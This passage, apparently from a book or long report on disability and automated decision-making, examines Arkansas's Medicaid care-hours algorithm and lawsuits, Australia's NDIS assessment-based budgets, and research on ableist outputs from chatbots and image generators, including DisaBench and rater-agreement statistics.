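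Neither family had to live with the cut for long, if at all, because both appealed and the state put the cuts on hold. But Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* describes three disabled people, Ginger Elder, Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore, who lost their care for several months under a later version of the system. Their aides had been helping them bathe, use the bathroom, get out of bed and cook, and most of these things can't wait until an appeal succeeds.

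The size of the cuts doesn't prove that the formula was wrong, because the nurses could have been giving people more care than they needed. This seems unlikely for Ledgerwood, if he really needed almost constant care. He was already getting the most that the old programme allowed, so the state had limited his hours by policy even when a nurse was in charge.

### What the courts decided

Ledgerwood and Jacobs sued the state in federal court in May 2016. A month later Ledgerwood won his separate appeal to the state's hearing officer, who found that the state had not adequately explained the cut. That took him out of the federal case. Welch dropped his mother's appeal so that the case could continue, and in October, after a three-day trial, Judge D. Price Marshall found that the state had not adequately explained her cut either. He barred the state from reducing her hours until it had sent a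 notice properly explaining why, and she died eleven days later, aged 90.

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others filed a new case in state court, arguing that Arkansas had not told the public enough about the formula before adopting it. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the state from cutting their hours, and in November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the justices agreed that the seven faced irreparable harm and were likely to win.

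They won on 14 May 2018. Griffen found that the state had not explained in its public notice what was changing in the assessment method or how significant the change was. He barred the state from using the formula to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. The state brought the formula back within days through an emergency rule. Griffen suspended that too, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the department in contempt of court.

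Legal Aid said the state could let nurses decide again. But George Failla, an official at the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote in June 2018 that his agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, replied that federal regulations don't require an algorithm, and that nurses had used their discretion before 2016 even though the state was already assessing people with an electronic tool. De Liban seems to have been right that a standard questionnaire doesn't have to lead to an automatic award. But the federal government was paying about 70% of the cost and could withhold the money, so the state had good reason to listen to Failla.

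State officials said they now had no lawful way to enrol anyone. By mid-June, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were overdue for their annual assessment. Stopping the formula also caused harm, some of it to disabled people who were not yet getting any care.

These rulings were all about procedure. None settled how many hours someone with cerebral palsy needs, or whether a state may leave that to an algorithm. Arkansas could lawfully have brought back the same formula, with the same hours for each group, after giving proper notice and taking public comment.

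### What correcting the code could repair

The litigation also revealed mistakes in the software. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the contractor's version failed to account for problems with diabetes and handled cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

A technical fix works well for this sort of mistake. An engineer can correct the code, rerun it on everyone's stored answers and restore the missing hours, which is much faster than retraining hundreds of nurses. Comparing people with similar needs but different diagnoses could also have exposed the mistake earlier. Someone who needed help with every meal should not have received less help because she had cerebral palsy.

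Correcting the software would have put people in the groups that the rules intended, but most would still have got fewer than 40 hours a week because that was the policy. Welch would still have received a letter that didn't explain why his mother was getting 35 hours, and a nurse who saw a need the questionnaire had missed still couldn't have added an hour. The lawsuits did more about these problems than an engineer could have.

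The lawsuits didn't stop Arkansas from using algorithms. In 2019 the state started using a different system, which the plaintiffs' lawyers describe in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* as less technically complex but still algorithmic. They say it found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. An audit of hours could easily have missed this. If the people who lost their eligibility had been getting fewer hours than average, removing them from the records would have raised the average for those who remained.

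Many of these people lost their care before they could appeal. The lawyers say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Elder sued in 2019, and Taylor and Dearmore joined her in 2020. In 2023 the state agreed to pay each of them $120,000 and to pay $100,000 for Legal Aid's costs. It also agreed to rewrite its notices, give people 35 days to appeal instead of 30, and report regularly on how many appeals it received. People who appeal on time now keep their care until the appeal is over, unless they choose otherwise.

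The last change would have prevented much of what happened to the three plaintiffs, whether or not the algorithm had assessed them correctly. It also gives the state a reason to decide appeals quickly, since the state has to keep paying until they are decided. But if the person loses her appeal, the change has only delayed the cut, and she may well lose if the people hearing the appeal have to apply the same formula.

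### The planned Australian assessment

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 750,000 disabled people. Staff at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) approve each person's plan and budget, and already use computers to draft the plans. According to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, software calculates a "typical support package" from a person's age, disability and level of function, and from what similar people need on average. Staff can then change it.

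Under a system called new framework planning, the budget would instead be based on a support needs assessment. An NDIA assessor would interview the disabled person using an adapted form of version 6 of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies developed the tool, which covers 12 areas of life, such as mobility, communication and self-care, and records how often and how much support someone needs in each. Information Age reports that assessments can last up to three hours.

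According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), the assessor also fills in a questionnaire about the person's circumstances, including where they live and how much their family helps. Another 23 assessments cover particular needs, such as epilepsy care, wheelchairs or changes to a home, and most rely on reports from health professionals.

The budget method is a set of rules for turning the results into money. It divides support into 18 categories. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*, a fact sheet on budgets, the government lists five ways of working out the amounts:

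| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Hours of support needed × hourly price | Help at home |
| Level of need compared with other people's | Therapy |
| A quote or a standard price | Home modifications |
| An amount set by policy | Private transport |
| One amount for everyone eligible | Specialised driving lessons |

Suppose an assessor finds that a woman needs 25 hours of help at home each week, and the rules deduct five hours because her mother helps. With an invented price of $70 an hour and invented amounts for everything else, her budget for a year might look like this:

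| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Help at home | 20 × $70 × 52 | $72,800 |
| Help in the community | Default amount | $8,000 |
| Wheelchair | Quote | $12,000 |
| Total | | $92,800 |

She could move money between the first two items but would have to spend the $12,000 on the wheelchair. If the assessor had recorded 22 hours instead of 25, she would have lost $10,920 a year, so the interview matters a great deal. But much of the total depends on policy. The government decides how many hours to deduct for her mother's help and sets the default amount, which it could reduce for everybody without changing any assessments.

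An official currently decides how much community support to fund, and the consultation paper proposes to replace that discretion with a standard amount. The fact sheet lists community support among the categories that depend on a person's relative level of need, so there may be several standard amounts.

Georgia van Toorn, a lecturer at the University of New South Wales, complained to Information Age in 2025 that the developers' sample assessment didn't show how scores would determine budgets. The government's later papers give the general methods but not the amounts, so a disabled person still can't work out what her budget would be. The government has said it will publish the details of the calculations later in 2026, after more testing.

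### Whether anyone could change the figure

In November 2025 NDIA managers explained the new system to several hundred staff in an online briefing, which a journalist later saw. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reports that a staff member asked who would decide on the funding. A director answered that the budget the system produced was "not a recommendation". Staff could accept the assessment behind it or ask for another, but they could not change the amount. Another senior manager said that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence.

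Disability organisations called this "robo-planning". The NDIA denied it, telling 9News that the assessment "is not automated and does not use artificial intelligence" (*The NDIS is introducing computer-generated plans. Here's what that means*, 2025). It added in its *Update on the new way of planning for the NDIS* that trained staff, "not automated systems", would continue to approve plans.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different steps. People would do the interview and approve the plan, but the organisations object to the step in between, where rules convert the assessment into an amount that the approver has to accept or send back. abilityNEWS argues that the agency should say, yes or no, whether an official can increase a budget that the model has produced. The August 2026 papers come close to saying no, because they state that officials will review each budget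 before approving a plan but that staff must follow the budget rules.

The dispute matters even more for appeals. Disabled people who disagree with the agency can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can currently change a plan itself. They brought 7,132 new cases in the year to June 2025, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of cases. In December 2025, agency executives told a Senate committee that most people would no longer be able to appeal their total funding to any outside body (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*). A health department official said Parliament had already passed the law allowing this in 2024, according to CathNews.

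A month later, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) gave a more reassuring account, stating that people keep their right to go to the tribunal. The tribunal could consider whether officials applied the budget rules correctly and whether the assessment captured the person's needs, and could arrange a new assessment if it didn't.

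This would be enough for the woman in the example if the assessor had written down 22 hours instead of 25. But if the assessor had got everything right and $8,000 was too little for the help she needed outside her home, the tribunal would have no mistake to correct. She could make up the difference by spending less on help at home, but then she would go without some of the help she needed there.

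People with Disability Australia, an organisation run by disabled people, worries in its *Submission on the NDIS Rules* (2026) that a second assessment with the same tool could repeat the faults of the first. It asks for different safeguards the second time, for assessors to consider evidence from people's own doctors and therapists, and for a person to write down the reasoning behind every decision. It also wants the government to explain publicly how scores are converted into funding.

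In a November 2025 survey, 85% of 340 respondents were concerned about an assessment based on I-CAN. Worried people are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true proportion may be lower, but respondents had some reason for concern. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, pointed out in March that nobody had yet tested the tool for validity or accessibility with autistic people. The government describes its method as independently validated, but an instrument can be valid for many disabled people and still work badly for an autistic woman who finds it hard to describe her needs to a stranger. Even a valid measure of her needs wouldn't show that the budget was large enough to meet them.

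A new law has made the position harder to follow. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (May 2026), Brennan, Sacher and Santow of the University of Technology Sydney warned that the bill would let computer programs exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, which they believed no Australian law had explicitly allowed before. They also thought it weakened people's rights to a review. As a warning, they cited a tool for assessing older people's care, whose results human assessors have to accept. It had drawn 834 requests for review by March 2026. That number alone doesn't show how often the tool was wrong, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the tool.

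Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, after the government and the main opposition party agreed on late amendments. Plan Partners' *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* says that one of these lets people have automated decisions reviewed by a person. This improves on the bill that Brennan and colleagues criticised. But a reviewer who has to apply the same budget rules will usually arrive at the same budget, so the amendment doesn't settle whether anyone could change the figure.

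The government originally planned to start using the new system in mid-2026, but now plans to start with adults in April 2027 and finish moving everyone over by December 2030. It has also promised to publish drafts of all the rules for further comment, so it could still give officials or the tribunal the power to change an amount.

### The case for formulas

People with Disability Australia criticises the new system at length, but it also calls decisions under the current one "highly inconsistent" and says that people with similar needs can get very different budgets depending on where they live and who plans their support. The government agrees, and blames the lack of any standard way to record what people need. It also argues that under the new system people would no longer have to spend time and money collecting medical reports. That would help those who may now get smaller budgets because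 they can't afford specialists.

The tribunal's figures offer some further support. The agency's decisions change in 73% of the cases people take to the tribunal, so its staff are presumably making many mistakes. But the 7,132 cases involve less than 1% of the people in the scheme, and those who appeal have more reason than most to think the agency got it wrong. The figures are also an argument for the tribunal, since many of these people would have been stuck with the original decision without it.

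A formula makes awards more consistent, but that doesn't always make them more accurate. Suppose five people each need 40 hours of care a week. Five nurses award them 32, 36, 40, 44 and 48 hours, while a formula gives each of them 34. Statisticians often measure accuracy by squaring each error and taking the average, which splits into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + spread

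| | Average error | Spread | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Formula, 34 hours | −6 | 0 | 36 |
| Formula, 38 hours | −2 | 0 | 4 |

The nurses are right on average but unfair to individuals, because two people with the same needs can end up 16 hours apart. The formula that gives everyone 34 hours treats them all alike but is slightly less accurate overall than the nurses, while the one that gives 38 hours is much more accurate. So a formula could be a great improvement if its level is set about right, but a government that wants to save money has a reason to set it too low.

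The example also assumes that the five people need the same amount of care. A formula treats people as having the same needs if they gave the same answers, and it can miss needs the questionnaire doesn't ask about. The result can also still depend partly on who does the assessment, because two assessors may record the same conversation differently. The agency could measure this by having pairs of assessors interview the same people separately, and having pairs of its current planners do the same for comparison.

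Critics sometimes overlook another advantage of formulas: a few people can challenge a formula for everyone it affects. Seven plaintiffs in Arkansas stopped a method that set hours for about 8,800 people. If hundreds of nurses had each been slightly too strict, every person affected would have had to bring her own case, and most would never have known anything was wrong. But this advantage depends on the state publishing the rules, and the notices in Arkansas explained so little that it took two lawsuits to get even that far.

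A reasonable compromise would be to let the formula set a starting amount, and let an official or a tribunal raise it, with written reasons, for someone whose needs it doesn't capture. The agency could publish how often this happened and for whom. If officials kept raising the budgets of people with epilepsy, for instance, that would be a good sign the formula needed changing. The scheme would cost more, and some inconsistency would return because some officials would be more generous than others. But a strict official couldn't reduce anyone's budget below the formula's amount.

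Cost is probably the main obstacle. The government wants the changes in the new law to save $37.8 billion by the end of the decade, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). NDIA's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) explains that the agency has already begun to reduce some support budgets, a process that will take 12 months. These cuts started six months before the first person is due to have a budget under the new method, so I-CAN did not cause them, and a better assessment tool would not restore the money.

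## Chatbots, ableism and who judges harm

Harm in a chatbot's reply is harder to describe than a shortage of care hours. A woman who thinks a formula has given her too few hours can say how many she needs. But if a chatbot calls a blind woman inspiring for cooking her own dinner, it has used no slur and said nothing false, and another blind woman might be pleased. Engineers can only reduce this sort of harm if somebody can recognise it. Since 2020 researchers have increasingly left that judgement to disabled people, who often disagree with one another.

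### From toxicity scores to focus groups

Many websites use toxicity classifiers, programs that score how abusive a comment is, to decide which comments to hide. Kim and colleagues recount that in 2020 Hutchinson and colleagues found these programs rated text as more toxic when it mentioned disability. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) call the method perturbation sensitivity analysis, which means changing a phrase and measuring how far the score moves. Suppose a classifier scores "I am a person" at 0.1 and "I am a deaf person" at 0.4. Neither sentence is abusive, yet the word "deaf" has added 0.3 to the score. A site that hid every comment scoring above 0.3 would hide a deaf woman's description of herself.

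Engineers can add harmless sentences about deaf people to the training data until the word "deaf" no longer changes a classifier's score. This is worth doing, since it lets disabled people talk about themselves online. But the classifier can still miss insults that contain no rude words, and chatbots seldom use rude words.

In 2023, Gadiraju and colleagues asked focus groups of disabled people about text written by language models. Participants found some of it helpful but also noticed subtle stereotypes. The paper's title, *I wouldn't say offensive but...*, suggests that these stereotypes weren't overtly offensive, so a toxicity score would have missed them.

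Newer models write about disability in a more positive tone, probably because developers tried to remove the negative bias. Bombieri and colleagues had three models each write 360 social media posts as disabled people, and compared them with real Reddit posts by disabled people. The models left out much of the difficulty and low mood in the real posts. When the prompt didn't mention disability, the models wrote more about careers and entertainment. People may post on Reddit because they are having a hard time, so the real posts could be gloomier than their authors' lives. Still, a developer who measured only positive language would have counted the models' posts as a success.

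### Tests designed with disabled people

Kim and colleagues introduce DisaBench, their set of tests for disability-related harm, with the example of a blind person who asks a chatbot how to fry an egg. The chatbot suggests touching the hot pan to check whether the egg is done. The reply is polite and on topic, but anyone who followed it would get burned.

The Microsoft team began with five online workshops where more than 100 disabled people described how AI models had failed them. Meanwhile, disabled contributors and specialists in red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) tried to provoke failures themselves. Over five more sessions, they agreed on 12 categories of harm. They kept a category only if it appeared in models' replies and disabled contributors recognised it as harmful, so the contributors could reject a category even if it was easy to measure.

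This gave them more power than an invitation to comment would have. But the rule excluded any harm that doesn't show up in a reply, such as a clinic replacing its receptionist with a chatbot, however much that harm mattered to them. The team found its workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, but most disabled adults in the United States don't have a job.

The 12 categories fall into five groups:

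| Kind of harm | Example | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Telling a blind person to touch a hot pan | 49 |
| Demeaning or unequal treatment | Responding with pity | 81 |
| Reinforcing harmful patterns | Listing outdoor dangers for someone afraid to leave the house | 22 |
| Denial of rights | Arguing that blind people should not vote | 11 |
| Digital strain | Giving a very long answer to someone with dyslexia | 12 |

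Of the 175 questions, 81 are ordinary and 94 are meant to provoke harm. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 answered all of them, giving 525 replies. Four raters with lived experience of disability divided the replies so that two judged each one, and a fifth person settled the 143 disagreements.

After this, 23.6% of the replies counted as harmful: 32.0% of Llama's, 22.9% of Grok's and 16.0% of Phi's. Ordinary questions drew harmful replies 13.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues don't say whether this figure includes the disputed replies. The overall rate was 37.3% for questions about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. All three models did worse on vision than on neurodiversity and learning. But the team wrote different questions for each disability, which may explain some of the gap.

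Standard safety tools missed nearly all of this. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the harmful replies and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%.

The researchers also rated the replies, and their employer's model did best, but the raters couldn't see which model had written each reply. A more serious gap is that nobody on the team was Deaf. Companies have since released much better models, so DisaBench's descriptions of failures are now more useful than its percentages.

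Some of these failures should be easy to correct. Developers could train a model on advice from blind cooks and then test it again on the question about eggs. The question about outdoor dangers is harder, because the user asked for the list. A chatbot may feed her fear by supplying it, but if it refuses, it is deciding for her what she can cope with reading. It could offer to talk about the fear first, but some users would find that patronising too.

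Kim and colleagues chose not to release an automated judge, but Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) relied on one in *Who Gets Left Behind?*. They had GPT-4.1 write general questions, such as how to make workplaces more accessible, and kept 35 after two people had checked them. They put the questions to 17 models and had GPT-4.1 count how many of nine types of disability each answer mentioned. Most models covered about half, and they mentioned speech impairments least. The test is easy to repeat, and the finding about speech is useful. But GPT-4.1, which wrote the questions and judged the answers, also scored highest. A model could also raise its score by naming all nine types in every answer, which would make its answers longer but not necessarily better.

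### How models and disabled people rate ableism

If models could recognise ableism reliably, they could check one another's replies. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested this on 175 ableist comments, mostly from social media, and 25 comments that were not ableist. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate the comments, along with four language models and three toxicity classifiers. The classifiers did badly, giving the ableist comments average toxicity scores of about 4 out of 10 or less, against 7.1 from disabled people. The language models came closer, and they could also rate ableism itself:

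| Average ableism rating out of 10 | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 |

Subtracting 1.2 from every score would bring Claude's averages close to those of disabled people, but it would do little to correct the scores that were furthest off. One comment said that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still hurts them. Disabled people gave it 1.33 because it objects to ableism. Claude gave it 6.6, and the subtraction would only lower that to 5.4, which is still far too high. A website that relied on such scores might delete disabled people's complaints about abuse, as could have happened with the early classifiers.

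The comparison slightly favours the human raters, who received definitions of toxicity and ableism, but the models did not. Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations, and the missing definitions can't easily account for their complaints. One comment claimed that blind people can't get migraines from light. Claude replied that this misunderstood disability in general, whereas a disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight. One participant described the models' attempts as "condemnation with no explanation", and participants wanted explanations that would teach the person who made the comment.

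A follow-up, *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025), used 100 of the comments to compare four American and four Indian models with disabled people in both countries. On the ableist comments, the American models' ratings averaged 8.6 and the Indian models' 6.1, while disabled Indians averaged 7.0 and disabled Americans 6.5. Two of the Indian models nearly matched the Indian raters' average, but the Indian models' explanations were often wrong. Some denied that depression or autism is a disability.

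In the first study, an earlier version of Gemini gave the ableist comments the lowest average score of any model. In the second, a newer version gave them the highest, 9.3. The second study used fewer comments, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly four points. If an engineer had corrected the earlier version by adding points to its scores, the same correction would have made the newer version's scores worse.

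The researchers also translated the comments into Hindi. Indian raters judged them about as harshly as in English, but the American models generally rated them less harshly. A comment asking what is wrong with someone scored 8.3 for toxicity in English and 3.2 in Hindi. Models also misread tone. Indian raters read a comment telling someone to love herself because love heals pain, and found the casual wording encouraging, like advice from a friend, and the formal wording dismissive. Llama rated them the other way round.

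More Hindi training data might help with this. It would not settle what the models should learn, because disabled people in the two countries sometimes gave opposite answers:

| Ableism rating out of 10 | Disabled Indians | Disabled Americans |
|---|---|---|
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Calling someone with ADHD a superhero | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.1 | 0.7 |

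Only three to five people in each country rated each comment, so the individual scores are rough, but the raters' explanations make the contrast more convincing. American raters said the question about a partner was rude but could apply to anyone, while Indian raters said it would make a disabled person fear that her partner stayed out of pity. The Indian raters mostly took the remark about positivity as sincere encouragement.

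Phutane and Vashistha describe Indian raters' judgements as their "ground truth", but they also say that Indians who liked the superhero comment overlooked its infantilising tone. These claims are inconsistent, because if Indian raters define what is harmful in India, they can't have overlooked anything. If they can be mistaken, researchers need some other reason for preferring one disabled person's judgement to another's.

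### When disabled raters disagree

DisaBench's raters had the same difficulty. Two raters agreed on 382 of the 525 replies, or 73%, but as with the autism specialists in the Canvas Dx trial, some of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The published totals imply that about 26.4% of the raters' labels were "harmful". Two people who each used that label at random, at that rate, would agree on about 61% of replies:

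0.264 × 0.264 + 0.736 × 0.736 ≈ 0.61

(0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.31

Kim and colleagues also report a mean agreement of 0.31 between pairs of raters. Agreement among the autism specialists would have been about 0.49. DisaBench's raters had an agreement of 0.09 on pity, barely better than chance.

The figure for pity comes from just 33 replies, and kappa can be misleading when one label is rare. If two raters each marked three of the 33 replies as harmful, with no overlap, they would agree on 82% of the replies but have a kappa below zero. The raters also agreed almost perfectly about which categories of question were most harmful, but much less about whether a particular reply was harmful.

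The share of harmful replies therefore depends heavily on how the team handles disagreement:

| Rule | Harmful replies | Share of 525 |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters call it harmful | 67 | 13% |
| A fifth person settles disputes | 124 | 24% |
| Either rater calls it harmful | 210 | 40% |

Kim and colleagues used the middle rule. The fifth person, an expert in red teaming without lived experience of disability, judged 86 of the 143 disputed replies safe. The project gave disabled people a veto over its categories but let this expert overrule a disabled rater in every dispute. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the expert flagged fewer subtle harms. Another disabled person might have been a better adjudicator, but would also have had to overrule one of the raters each time.

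A low kappa means different things for different kinds of judgement. A blind cook who warns against touching a hot pan is right for reasons that anyone can check, and the raters agreed relatively well about physical harm. Pity can't be checked that way. A person is usually the best judge of whether she minds a sympathetic reply, but someone else can answer differently without being wrong. If people want to be spoken to in different ways, we should expect low agreement about pity. It doesn't show that the raters were careless, or that non-disabled people would judge better. But it does mean that a company can't treat one disabled adviser's opinion of a reply as the community's.

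### When disabled readers prefer the AI

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) seems to pose a more direct challenge to lived experience. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write seven short stories about people with different disabilities. Then 110 disabled people, all with degrees and some training in diversity or disability, marked the ableist phrases, explained what was wrong and suggested corrections. GPT-4o did the same. More than 100 other disabled people compared the two sets of notes, believing that AI had written both.

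They agreed with GPT-4o's notes and those from disabled people equally often, 72.3% of the time. But when they chose between the two sets, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's, 23.4% preferred those from disabled people and 32.7% had no preference. They liked GPT-4o's notes mainly for being clear, concise and consistent.

The human notes combined answers from several people. GPT-4o drafted the summaries, and the researchers edited them to restore participants' wording and kept conflicting points instead of choosing between them. The study therefore did not directly compare a machine with a disabled person. Readers understandably found the human notes wordy and sometimes inconsistent, and a single disabled editor might have done much better. In six of the seven groups, readers rated the human notes slightly higher for spotting ableist phrases. In six, they rated GPT-4o's corrections slightly higher. These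 differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that disabled people were at least as good at recognising the problem and GPT-4o was better at writing it up.

Disabled readers expressed this preference, so it also doesn't take authority away from disabled people. But it is a reason not to assume that they will find an explanation more useful because disabled people wrote it. Some readers called GPT-4o's tone sterile, much as Phutane and colleagues' participants had found other models cold, but clear notes can still be useful when their tone isn't warm.

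GPT-4o also changed some readers' minds. One autistic reader saw nothing ableist in a story until the notes pointed it out. She may have learned something, or she may have given up a reasonable opinion because the explanation was fluent. A Deaf reader was not persuaded and complained that GPT-4o had weakened a character by removing the mention of her deafness. A writing tool could reduce both risks by presenting its corrections as suggestions and offering several versions.

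### What users gain, and how disclosure changes advice

Many disabled people use chatbots despite these faults. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which autistic people described chatbots as courteous and clear, and said that chatbots made communicating less tiring. In the paper's own simulations, though, GPT-4o-mini portrayed autistic characters as struggling and dependent on others to accommodate them.

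Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested whether such assumptions affect advice. They put everyday dilemmas to six models, sometimes adding that the user was autistic, and collected 345,000 replies. In a typical dilemma, a tired worker asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home. On average, the models were 2.4 times as likely to advise turning down an invitation if the user disclosed autism. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that advice about 74% of the time with the disclosure and 16% without it. Most models also became more likely to advise against going on dates, trying new things or confronting people.

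Eleven autistic adults who saw examples of chatbot advice disagreed about it. One was furious that a model had discouraged someone from asking out a potential partner. Another appreciated the caution because she didn't want to be pushed into burnout. Sometimes the same person found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

Someone who mentions that she is autistic presumably wants the chatbot to take it into account. A developer who applied the usual fairness test, and made the advice identical with and without the disclosure, would make the chatbot ignore it. A better response would be to ask whether she wants to go and what would make the evening easier. Wohn and colleagues also suggest a control that lets users choose between cautious and more adventurous advice, though someone asking for help may not know which she needs.

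### When a chatbot remembers

Chatbots increasingly carry information from one conversation to the next, so disclosing a disability can affect replies long afterward. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans about this. Many preferred to state a need rather than a diagnosis, such as by asking for wheelchair-accessible places to go. Half found it easier to tell a chatbot about a disability than to tell people. One blind participant had told ride-hailing drivers about their blindness so that the drivers would call out their name, and some drivers had then cancelled the trip.

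Seven participants welcomed chatbot memory because it saved them from repeating themselves, which matters especially to people who type slowly. But chatbots also used the remembered information where participants didn't want it. One participant with muscular dystrophy had mentioned that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. Whenever the chatbot suggested an evening glass of water, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant gave up correcting it and now scrolls past the advice. Another chatbot confused a participant with one of their clients.

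Chatbots also failed to use information they had stored. When the same participant said they felt unwell, the chatbot suggested getting up for a walk. Another participant was warned not to stand up too quickly, although they had named a condition that prevents them from standing. Developers could address such mistakes by checking each suggestion against the limits a user has stated. This would not have helped a participant who cited an anxiety disorder when asking for gentle feedback, since the chatbot recognized the request but in effect disputed it by telling them to get better at handling criticism.

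The interviewer suggested letting users decide, message by message, what a chatbot should remember. Four of the eight people who discussed this rejected it. One said they couldn't know in advance when a fact would become relevant. Others wanted to see what the chatbot had stored, set a date for deleting it, or have the chatbot say when it was using something from an earlier conversation. Such controls would be useful because users often don't choose what gets stored. Taheri and colleagues cite a study of 80 ChatGPT users in which the system had created 96% of the stored memories without being asked, and 35% of users had health information in their stored memories.

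These controls would do less for people who distrust the company behind the chatbot. One participant, who was quickly rejected for an internship at such a company, wondered whether the company had read what they had told its chatbot about their difficulties. The participant had no evidence of this and no way to check. Taheri and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents said they would rather have AI than a person read their sensitive documents if the tool neither kept nor shared the images. If a technology company would receive the images, only 17% of disabled respondents preferred AI.

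## Image generators and datasets owned by disability communities

An image generator turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. If someone types "a disabled person at work", the model chooses most of the details, including the disability, the job and the person's facial expression. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) describes how 25 disabled people in eight focus groups reacted to such pictures. Its co-authors include Cynthia Bennett, who worked with Keyes on the case against fairness tests.

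*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants kept seeing the same crude stereotypes for each disability. The people in the pictures tended to look sad, lonely, inactive or incapable. A wheelchair or other device often stood out more than the person using it, which participants called "dehumanizing". They had to keep rewording their prompts to get more varied pictures. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which four popular models also disproportionately showed disabled people as elderly, sad or in wheelchairs.

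An engineer could count the wheelchairs in a model's images and train the model to draw fewer of them, but the remaining wheelchair users might all still look sad and alone.

For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study led by Microsoft, researchers used 2024 and 2025 models from Google, OpenAI and Stability AI to generate pictures of blind people and people with dwarfism. Some pictures showed a blind person wearing a blindfold or someone with dwarfism with a beard and pointy ears, and others left out the disability. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts at each prompt to get a picture without such faults. They don't say how often each model failed, and companies have released newer generators since. Mack, Jiang and colleagues also say in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (2026) that generators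 often still produce stereotyped and inaccurate pictures of disabled people.

The pointy ears probably come from the training data. In Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, Anja Thieme blames the many pictures of mythical dwarves online. Developers can make the problem worse when they clean their data, because the programs that discard "low-quality" pictures often discard pictures of marginalised groups. Some of these programs rely on CLIP, which often failed to recognise blind people's equipment. Common automatic scores for generated pictures have similar faults, and may be high for a picture that shows a Braille display as a sheet of paper.

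### The risks of better pictures

One way to improve how image generators depict disabled people is to collect realistic photographs of them and train the generators on those. The ORBIT project did something similar with videos of objects, and the StammerTalk volunteers did so with recordings of speech. But photographs show people's faces, and anyone can use the improved generators.

In March 2025, 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* described a network of Instagram accounts that stole videos from real creators and used AI to make the women in them look as if they had Down syndrome. The accounts sold sexual content through other sites. In eNCA's *AI used to make 'fetishised' images of disabled women*, the head of Disability Rights UK calls the images exploitation and compares them to freak shows. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) cites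 reports of similar accounts imitating people with vitiligo and albinism.

These images would pass a test of realism, and more accurate training data could make the next ones more convincing. But the people behind the accounts created them without any dataset made by disabled people, so withholding a few hundred photographs would hardly have stopped them.

The people in the photographs face a more direct risk. Members of the organisations that worked with Microsoft feared that bullies might use their pictures, or that their faces might appear in AI-generated images. The project lead at one organisation recalled people turning photographs of disabled people into memes. *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023) found that few studies had explored how disabled people view the use of their data.

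### What three organisations wanted to show

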